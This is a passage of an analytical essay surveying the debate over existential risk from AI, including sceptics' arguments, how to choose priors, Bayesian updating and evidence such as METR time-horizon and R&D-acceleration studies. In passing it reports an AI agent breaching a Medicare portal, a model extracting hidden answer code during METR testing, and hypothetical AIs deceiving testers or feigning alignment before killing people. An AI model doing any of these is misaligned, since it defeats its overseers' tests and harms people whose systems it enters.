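A more basic criticism is that gradual effects do not make a technology normal. Oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how different the labour market will look in 2035. But the pace of adoption is a fact about institutions, and it does not settle what kind of technology they are adopting. Change could take fifty years and still be unlike anything that came before. Someone who always reasons from earlier technologies would also fail to recognise the first one that was fundamentally different.

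Part of this disagreement is about the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal, so for them a normal technology can still transform the world. The dispute over risk depends more on whether people would have time to correct their mistakes, and slow change would often give them that time. When a faulty tool reaches ten hospitals in its first year, doctors can find the fault before it reaches a thousand. But even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, a sudden disaster could still start in one place, much as a laboratory could leak a virus while most hospitals were still using paper records.

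Narayanan and Kapoor separate the two questions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their claim that jobs will change slowly depends on how quickly AI spreads, while their claims about safety depend on society's ability to withstand misuse. They acknowledge that many readers have accepted the first argument but found the second unconvincing. Those readers are consistent, because the history of electricity supports the expectation that offices will change slowly but doesn't by itself show that a misaligned system would be easy to contain.

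By November 2026 the two had moved closer to their opponents on the pace of research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. They sort views of AI by whether a person takes its potential seriously and whether that person takes seriously the obstacles between a capability and its effects. They think many heads of AI companies see only the potential and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, and they are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics do the same. Others see only the obstacles and want AI to fit institutions as they are now.

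Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both questions and use medicine to illustrate the consequences. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Believers in superintelligence tend to ignore the trials, while defenders of the existing system mention them but go no further. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe.

They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to have founded a research organisation, STABL, to measure progress towards it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that it might be possible, but thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely than a single moment when it begins. Irving expects the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks to narrow, but the newer essay describes it as widening. In the team's first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers rejected.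 The team plans to repeat the tests with better models, and the results could prove them wrong.

Rapid progress is much less of a problem for this version of the view than for one that predicts stagnation. But there is a tension between this version and the 2025 essay, in which slow adoption was a large part of what kept people safe, because its authors now want to remove some of the obstacles so that AI's benefits arrive sooner. They could reply that a government can speed up drug trials without giving AI control of a power grid, and that society should build up its resilience at the same time. That is plausible, but it makes safety depend on deliberate choices, whereas the earlier argument relied more on institutions being naturally slow.

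### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker's objection is more fundamental because he doubts that superintelligence is a sensible idea. On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and he stood by his view that most AI doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander answered in October, and Pinker replied at length in November.

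Alexander first takes up a two-part argument from Pinker. Pinker says that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity of power, on a line that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and finally to a being that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and bad at others. He also argues that such a system can know only what observation and experiment have revealed about the world.

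In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still. His argument doesn't require a being that knows everything. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but knows of no good reason to expect that just below the human level. He also complains that Pinker doubted further progress at several earlier stages and was wrong each time.

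Alexander then defends the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. Likewise, the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in these skills.

The pattern among models is weaker evidence of a single underlying ability than it looks. A newer model has usually had more computing power and more training data of every kind, so it would improve at most things even if the abilities involved were unrelated. Rich countries win more medals in both swimming and shooting, but this doesn't show that they are the same skill. Still, Alexander's argument doesn't need a single underlying ability, because if models keep improving at most tasks together, for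 whatever reason, they will pass people at more and more of them.

A system also doesn't have to be good at everything to be dangerous. An AI with the four skills on Geoffrey Irving's list, which include hacking and planning, would be a threat even if it were very bad at plumbing and so fit Pinker's description of a mechanism that solves some problems and not others.

The second part of Pinker's argument is stronger. Suppose a drug trial has to follow patients for five years. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person might design the trial in an afternoon, but it would still wait five years for the result. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about any knowledge that requires experiments on people, since no society is likely to let AI run such experiments without limit.

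How much protection the need for experiments gives depends on the subject. Alexander mentions that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. But a proof needs no laboratory, so this shows little about how quickly AI could learn biology. Writing software and breaking into computers are more like mathematics, because a program can try an attack and see at once whether it worked. The need for experiments is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will cure most diseases within a year or two, but a much weaker reason to think that computer systems are safe from AI. An AI can also learn from experiments that people have already done and written up.

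Another argument of this kind is that intelligence has diminishing returns. The writer Richard Hanania made this case in an article that led to the email discussion published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. It may well be true of forecasting, where chance limits what anyone can know. But in a contest, a small advantage can be decisive. A chess player who is only slightly better than an opponent will still win most long matches.

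Pinker's earlier objections concern the goals an AI would have. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that people confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, humans seek dominance because they evolved in competition with one another, not because intelligence requires it. He also ridiculed the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. He objected that engineers brilliant enough to build such a machine would have to be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and that a machine clever enough to conquer humanity would have to be too stupid to understand what its makers meant.

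Advocates of urgent caution mostly agree that intelligence and motivation are separate, but they see this as a reason for concern. If intelligence does not make a system want power for its own sake, it does not make it want what people want either. To the objection that an intelligent AI would not be stupid enough to misunderstand its developers, they reply that it could understand them and still pursue something else, just as a tax lawyer may know what the legislature intended and still look for a loophole. The argument that testing would catch such behavior is harder to dismiss. It fails only if the AI can fool the tests, so the dispute returns to whether AI can deceive its developers.

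Pinker's November reply describes the darker ending of "AI 2027", in which a superintelligent AI behaves well until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then in 2030, when it finds people too much of an obstacle, it kills them with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker also notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three.

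The story sounds far-fetched when Pinker retells it, and it is very unlikely, as is any detailed story about the future, including a peaceful one. But Alexander's odds are for AI killing everyone in some way or other, and the improbability of one story is little evidence about that. Still, Pinker is entitled to ask where those odds come from. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins's (2026) satire of the exchange, Pinker calls them "moods with decimal points" and continues to insist that intelligence is a mechanism.

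In the satire, Robbins also makes the serious point that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and that neither wants a ban.

### Williams and the timetable

Williams (2026) is also sceptical in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, but concedes much more. He says the people he is criticising believe that recursive self-improvement will begin within a few years, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will then transform the world very fast, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade.

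Williams accepts the direction of each belief but disputes its speed and scale. He grants that AI will do more and more AI research, become more capable than people at many things and change society a great deal. But he expects self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation to be more gradual. One of his general reasons is that extraordinary events are rare, so claims about them need strong evidence.

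Williams calls this position "responsible AI scepticism" to distinguish it from scepticism that denies what AI can already do. A responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete or assume that the human mind contains something no machine could reproduce. Williams lists recent progress that favours the other side, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician found with Claude in November. He counts Pinker and Narayanan as responsible sceptics too.

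A forecast of faster technological progress may still matter even if it overestimates the speed. If a century of progress took 40 years instead of ten, the forecast would be off by a factor of four, but technology would still be advancing two and a half times as fast as before. The extra 30 years would be very valuable if researchers used them to study alignment and governments used them to learn from smaller failures. Even Carlsmith, whose argument allows for slower progress, estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe.

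Williams admits he knows of no conclusive argument against the faster forecasts. Sceptics therefore have to accept that their opponents might be right, and he thinks this should weigh heavily when societies decide what to do. His position supports restraint about predictions much more clearly than restraint about policy. A person could share all his doubts and still favour strong precautions, because someone who doubts that an event will happen soon may still give it a 10% chance.

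### Marcus and the harms of today

Williams says a responsible sceptic should not confidently predict that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, is about to hit a wall. The phrase "hit a wall" comes from a 2022 essay by Marcus. Models have improved enormously since then, and anyone who expected the method to stall has had to explain that progress. But Marcus's complaint about talk of extinction does not depend on that forecast.

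In the spring of 2023 Marcus wrote that his immediate worry was mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems that millions of people use anyway, rather than superintelligence. Criminals can use such systems for fraud, and propagandists can use them to flood the internet with lies. He fears that politicians and journalists will neglect these harms if they spend their time on the end of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor list more harms, including discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, such harms matter far more than the catastrophic ones.

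Some critics think talk of doom makes AI less safe. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, cites an OpenAI agent that breached a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Korman considers mundane dangers like this the real ones, and blames AI companies for making them worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". Pinker also accepts that the dangers of AI are real but suspects that doomerism is counterproductive.

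Neither side can easily claim the Medicare breach as its own example. It was an ordinary security failure that ordinary precautions might have stopped, but it also involved an AI agent getting into a government system it should not have entered. A company that limited what its agents could reach would reduce both dangers, so the two concerns compete less here than Korman suggests.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments on whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries about AI. The 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were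 more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, which is that people have a limited amount of worry. The experiments didn't measure whether legislators run out of time or companies run out of money. For example, a parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year and gives six to superintelligence has only four left for fraud and surveillance. Even if that happens, it is a drawback of talking about extinction that doesn't make extinction less likely, and someone who thinks the risk is high could accept it.

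### Which claims each view denies

| | Accepts | Doubts or denies |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will become much more capable, may take over more of AI research, and can deceive its testers | Capability will bring power, and society will have too little time to react |
| Pinker | AI has real dangers | A single scale of intelligence leads to superintelligence, and such a system would turn on people |
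| Williams | AI will do more research, speed up progress and surpass people in many areas | All this will happen within a few years, and on the scale that advocates expect |
| Marcus | Unreliable AI already does serious harm and needs regulation | AI will kill everyone by 2030, and anyone has shown in convincing detail how it could |

None of these views includes a strong argument that developers can reliably give the right aims to a system more capable than its supervisors. Their supporters mostly expect that such a system will not exist soon or will not have the power to do lasting damage, so different evidence would weaken different views. If AI began to do most AI research next year, Williams would have to give up much of his timetable, while Narayanan and Kapoor could keep most of their argument. An AI that was no smarter than its users but kept gaining access nobody had given it would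 do more to weaken their argument.

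## Choosing a starting probability

A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence, such as the results of a new safety test. Two people can interpret the results the same way and still end up with very different probabilities if one started at 0.01% and the other at 20%. Much of the dispute between urgent caution and restraint is about which prior to start from, and some supporters of restraint think the available estimates are too poor to use.

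### The case against numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, by reasoning from a trusted theory, or by having a record of good judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk well from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be accurate enough to set a price. Reference classes are harder to choose for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but a forecaster could also treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change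 of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much less like anything in the record. In their view, a forecaster can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Theory can make up for a lack of observed cases when the system is purely physical. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to ruin farming worldwide, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI research and government will develop.

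Without another basis for a starting probability, we have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, showing reliably that this forecaster is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

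The example makes the problem look harder than it is, because few of its imaginary questions are about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 500 unrelated events a 1% chance, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be less than 1%, so the forecaster almost certainly exaggerates small risks. But someone who exaggerates the risk of coups and earthquakes might still be right about AI, so the objection holds in that case.

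Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is only about public policy. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a guess isn't a good enough one. They don't object to such forecasts in research or private decisions, or in principle to giving a probability to a unique event. So someone who only wants to form a view of the dispute can accept most of their argument and still choose a starting probability.

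Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker when they use it against particular policies. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented under the essay that someone who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that a restriction would raise it. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, asks in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* how much Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would raise the risk. They also say that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for governments, but it is not a reason to believe the risk is low.

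### Percentages and expertise

In September 2026, critics repeated the objection more bluntly in response to Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Shendruk (2026) called such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and said that only the speaker's reputation supports it. Gold (2026) complained in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate. Epidemiologists in the Covid pandemic could study infected populations and compare earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI.

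The estimates vary widely, as one would expect of hunches. Wright (2026) reports in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* that Dario Amodei has given a range of 10% to 25%, Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, 5% to 50%, and Daniel Kokotajlo 70%. Hubinger once put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80%. That doesn't contradict his later figure, because the older one covered more than extinction and had no ten-year limit. But differences in wording are unlikely to explain the whole spread. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC 10% was "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

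The critics are right that these figures are opinions and that listeners should not treat them as measurements, but leaving out the number doesn't make an opinion better founded. Gold would prefer people to warn of serious risks without a percentage, but "serious" is as vague as Jacob Coxon's "could". Hickman cites a study in which 23 NATO officers differed widely on what various expressions of likelihood meant.

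She also describes forecasts of the Russian invasion of Ukraine. On Metaculus the estimate rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while Al Jazeera ran a headline on February 9 ruling out an invasion. This was a single success, and forecasters know of many past invasions. But it shows why numbers are useful to someone who expects to learn more, because a reader can see how far an estimate has moved. Gold accepts that probabilities can help people compare beliefs and revise them.

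Harford worries that even an accurate number may not help. He retells the story of a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want but gave little thought to what form it would take. Much of the demand was for laptops and games consoles. Someone who settles on a 5% chance of AI catastrophe could make the same mistake by never asking what kind of catastrophe it would be or what would prevent it.

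### What science admits as evidence

In *Science and speculation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, compares science with a court. Judges exclude rumours about a suspect to protect people from prejudice, even though a rumour can be some evidence of guilt. Cotra says scientists are similarly strict so that people who start with different views can agree on the result. But this strictness means they reach the truth slowly. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, and Cotra reckons that something like a scientific consensus took about eighty years to form.

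Cotra disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger but is more sympathetic to their essay than most people who share her fears. If governments relaxed their standards of evidence, she would expect vaccine bans sooner than thoughtful AI laws. Yet she thinks the same strict standards could get people killed with AI, because the technology changes faster than anyone can study it. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When its researchers tried to study tools from later that year, the experiment broke down because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of doing their usual tasks without AI.

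She still thinks researchers have a chance of reaching a consensus in time, since each new model gives them more to test. Until then, a claim may fall short of the scientific standard and still deserve a probability well above zero. Arrhenius is a favorable example because people remember him for being right. Many other speculative arguments of the 1890s were never borne out, so calling an argument speculative doesn't settle whether to give it 1% or 30%.

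A more sweeping objection is that there is no rational basis for any concern. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued this in a video, on the grounds that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would need to carry out to build one smarter than people. If they could, she argued, they would have built it already. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this reasoning isn't specific to AI, since nobody knows exactly how to build any technology that doesn't exist yet. Accepting it would also mean dismissing economists' forecasts of long-run growth, which rely on new inventions, and the August 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.

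Häggström also recounts that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story is a good counterexample to Hattiangadi's rule, but it is not evidence that superintelligence is coming. Scott Alexander once liked the story as a warning against overconfidence, but he admits in an Astral Codex Ten essay that it resembles the argument that AI must be safe because people once worried needlessly about coffee, which he finds absurd.

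Häggström's reply does little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they object to putting a probability on extinction but are willing to forecast new technology. In 2024 they agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that AI would match people on certain graduate exams before 2040, although they thought the exams had little bearing on the real world.

### Default scepticism

The simplest way to choose a starting probability, if one is worth having, is to expect the near future to resemble the past. Williams calls this default scepticism, the view that crazy things rarely happen. Advocates of urgent caution predict a change at least as large as the arrival of farming or industry. Two such changes in about 12,000 years is one every 600 decades, so someone who knew nothing about the present decade would start with a probability below 0.2% for such a change in this decade, and a lower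 one for a catastrophe.

But people do know something about the present decade. In the discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade when AI progress has already surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. Hardly any of the other 599 decades fit that description. This is a good reason to start above 0.2%, though it doesn't establish how far above. Someone who raises the prior because of recent progress would also be counting that progress twice if they then used it as new evidence to update the prior.

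### Three reference classes

Past technologies are the most reassuring reference class. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander imagines someone counting a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed everyone. That record doesn't imply a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary safe invention to the count, which gives 1 in 102, or about 1%. The rule tends to give a high estimate here because, before counting any cases, it treats a 90% rate of catastrophe as just as likely as a 1% rate. Someone who knows how ploughs and telephones work could reasonably choose a much lower number. It is less clear that AI belongs in this class, since no earlier invention could make its own plans.

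Failed predictions of doom are another reference class. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor collects a century of them. The former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin expected air power to wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies had fought with pikes and muskets. People later expected fallout to poison the whole Earth, and in 1968 the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation within a decade. Landau-Taylor thinks the public has a strong appetite for such stories. If so, widespread belief in one is poor evidence that it is true. He still says that each prediction deserves examination on its technical merits.

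Some of these predictions failed partly because people acted on the danger. Landau-Taylor himself describes how wealthy countries made industry filter and treat its waste in the 1970s, after which the smog cleared and the rivers recovered. A list of false alarms also leaves out dangers people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. As Alexander points out in the Astral Codex Ten essay on coffee, the list is useful only to someone who knows that needless fears are more common than neglected dangers, and hardly anyone has tried to count both.

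The most alarming class is species that met a more capable one. Alexander offers about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species arose from an earlier human-like one and wiped it out. With twelve out of twelve, Laplace's rule would give a 93% probability of the same outcome in the next case. That is far too high, though the class is still a reason to take the danger seriously. Fossils rarely show what happened. An early species can disappear by gradually evolving into the next one, without being killed off, and modern humans interbred with Neanderthals as well as replacing them. These species also competed for the same food and land, and none of them had designed its successor.

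Alexander doesn't endorse either count. He uses them to illustrate what some people call "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. He argues that anyone who relies on a base rate has to justify choosing it. Past technologies are a better guide if AI remains a tool, and rival species if it pursues its own aims. The choice between them therefore depends on the same claims about goals and control that the two sides already dispute.

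### When nobody could have survived to observe it

A prediction of human extinction can appear in the historical record only as a failure, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that leave no observers, such as very large asteroid impacts.

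*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) presents a simple model of the effect. To illustrate, suppose a catastrophe strikes 50 out of 100 planets, and observers survive on only 5 of those 50. That leaves 55 planets with observers, of which 5, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. The true rate was 50%, more than five times as high. If nobody ever survived a catastrophe, observers would find none in their planet's past, however common catastrophes were.

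Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record isn't biased in this way. One reason to doubt the bias is that a high risk makes it less likely that there will be any historians. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed anything else, but still has good reason to suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose. Similarly, a long history of survival may be evidence of safety. This depends on whether people may count their own existence as evidence, which philosophers haven't settled.

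Even if past survival was pure luck, that doesn't mean a catastrophe is now due. A commenter on *A pin and a balloon* gives the example of a tank that survived a dozen battles because every shot happened to miss. Its chance of surviving the next battle is the same as any other tank's.

For AI there is a simpler reason why "it has never happened" is weak evidence. Nobody has ever run a superintelligence, so there have been no trials. Likewise, the absence of plane crashes before 1903 was no evidence about the safety of flying. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far doesn't solve the problem either. As titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, this would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only for current systems.

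Smaller disasters are more informative because people survive to observe them. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Nobody can check the 2050 figure for a long time, but if smaller disasters prove much more common than forecast, forecasters should probably raise their estimates for the larger ones too.

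### Combining the classes

A person who can't decide between reference classes can give each one a weight for how well it seems to fit, multiply the weight by the risk in that class, and add the results. The weights must add up to 100%, and every risk must refer to the same event over the same period.

Suppose someone gives 90% weight to the view that AI is like earlier technologies, which implies a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe by 2050, and 10% weight to the view that it is like a more capable species, which implies a 30% risk. The combined probability is 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 30%, or 0.09% + 3%, which is about 3.1%. About 97% of that total comes from the species comparison, which this person thinks probably doesn't fit. Doubling the risk under the technology comparison would raise the total only to about 3.2%, while doubling the weight on the species comparison would raise it to about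 6.1%.

| Weight on the class with a 30% risk | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 3.1% |
| 25% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 15% |

A sceptic should therefore spend less time proving that ordinary technologies are safe and more time arguing that AI is one of them. The weights are still a matter of judgement, so the calculation doesn't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, but it does show which judgement matters. Someone who finds 3.1% absurdly high has to say whether the 10% or the 30% is wrong.

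The average can also mislead. An average of about 3% hides the fact that the person in the example thinks the risk is most likely 0.1% but might be 30%. Bates makes a similar point in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* about estimates whose uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but he prefers to show the whole range. If one person is nearly certain that the risk is 3% and another gets 3% by averaging 0.1% and 30%, the second will change their estimate much more when they learn which class fits.

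### Mistakes in choosing a prior

People can easily pick a reference class that suits the conclusion they already favor. Someone who doubts the danger thinks of the printing press, while someone who fears it thinks of the Neanderthals. One remedy is to write down the classes and their weights before calculating the probability, and to include at least one class that an opponent would choose. It is legitimate to change the weights afterwards because of a new argument about which class fits, but not because the result is unwelcome.

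Another mistake is to treat "I don't know" as a probability of zero. Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of this in the essay on safe uncertainty. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, that extinction is only one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead. Alexander replies that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but few people would conclude there was nothing to worry about. He adds that listing a hundred possible outcomes doesn't make each one 1% likely, because anyone can lengthen the list. Cowen could still argue that the benefits justify the risk, but he would then have to roughly estimate the risk.

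Timothy Gowers agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety because he didn't know how worried he should be about AI. He began reading about the subject when he agreed to join.

It is equally wrong to treat "I don't know" as 50%. Alexander would give 50% to a statement made of nonsense words because he knows nothing about it, but nobody knows that little about AI. The rule also contradicts itself. Someone who doesn't know, and so gives 50% to extinction by 2030 and 50% to extinction by 2040, has left no chance of extinction in the years between.

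## Updating on evidence from AI systems

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new finding should change a probability. It is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a test has a 90% chance of catching a model deceiving its testers if alignment is hard, but only a 30% chance if alignment is easy. If the test catches the model, the likelihood ratio in favour of "alignment is hard" is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3.

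Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but anyone can ask how much more strongly one side would have expected the finding than the other. If both sides would have expected it equally, the ratio of their probabilities is 1 and neither has a reason to change its view, however alarming or impressive the finding is.

In one study, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was 20% in a worried group and 0.12% in a sceptical group. A person who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 triples those odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. A person who starts at 0.12% has odds of about 1 to 832, and the same finding raises them to 3 to 832, or about 0.36%.

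| Independent findings, each with a ratio of 3 | Starting at 20% | Starting at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.36% |
| 2 | 69% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 87% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 95% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 98% | 23% |

The sceptic needs about five such findings to reach the probability the worried person started with. The sceptic moves by a quarter of a percentage point while the other moves by 23 points, but both have multiplied their odds by the same number, so the smaller move is not a sign of stubbornness.

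Most findings about AI bear on one claim in the argument, not directly on catastrophe. Suppose someone gives 30% to superintelligence by 2035 and 20% to catastrophe if it arrives by then, so the risk by that route is 6%. A finding about the speed of progress with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the 30% to 56% and the risk to about 11%. Applying the ratio directly to the 6% would wrongly give 16%. For someone who gives only 1% to catastrophe if superintelligence arrives by then, the same finding raises the risk from 0.3% to about 0.6%, and no amount of progress could raise it above 1%. Rapid progress supports short timelines, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will be misaligned.

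### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each task in a set, mostly software work. It runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

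A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Because a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, it would complete a project of five such tasks in a row only about 3% of the time if nobody corrected it in between.

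The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate could still be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, and ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models solved more of the tasks. Correcting one mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

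*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If so, the recent doublings are more impressive than many of the early ones. Cheating also complicates the measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to one task, and its score depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

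*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about 18 months of progress, so real work could be a year and a half behind the benchmark. But Naam finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, which would be a much better reason to expect slow change than the current gap is.

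### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears most directly on recursive self-improvement. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, held about fifteen interviews, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as in that period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

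That interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

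Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on METR's judgement than on data they can check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This counts in METR's favour, because evaluators are less likely to persuade themselves of a result they did not expect.

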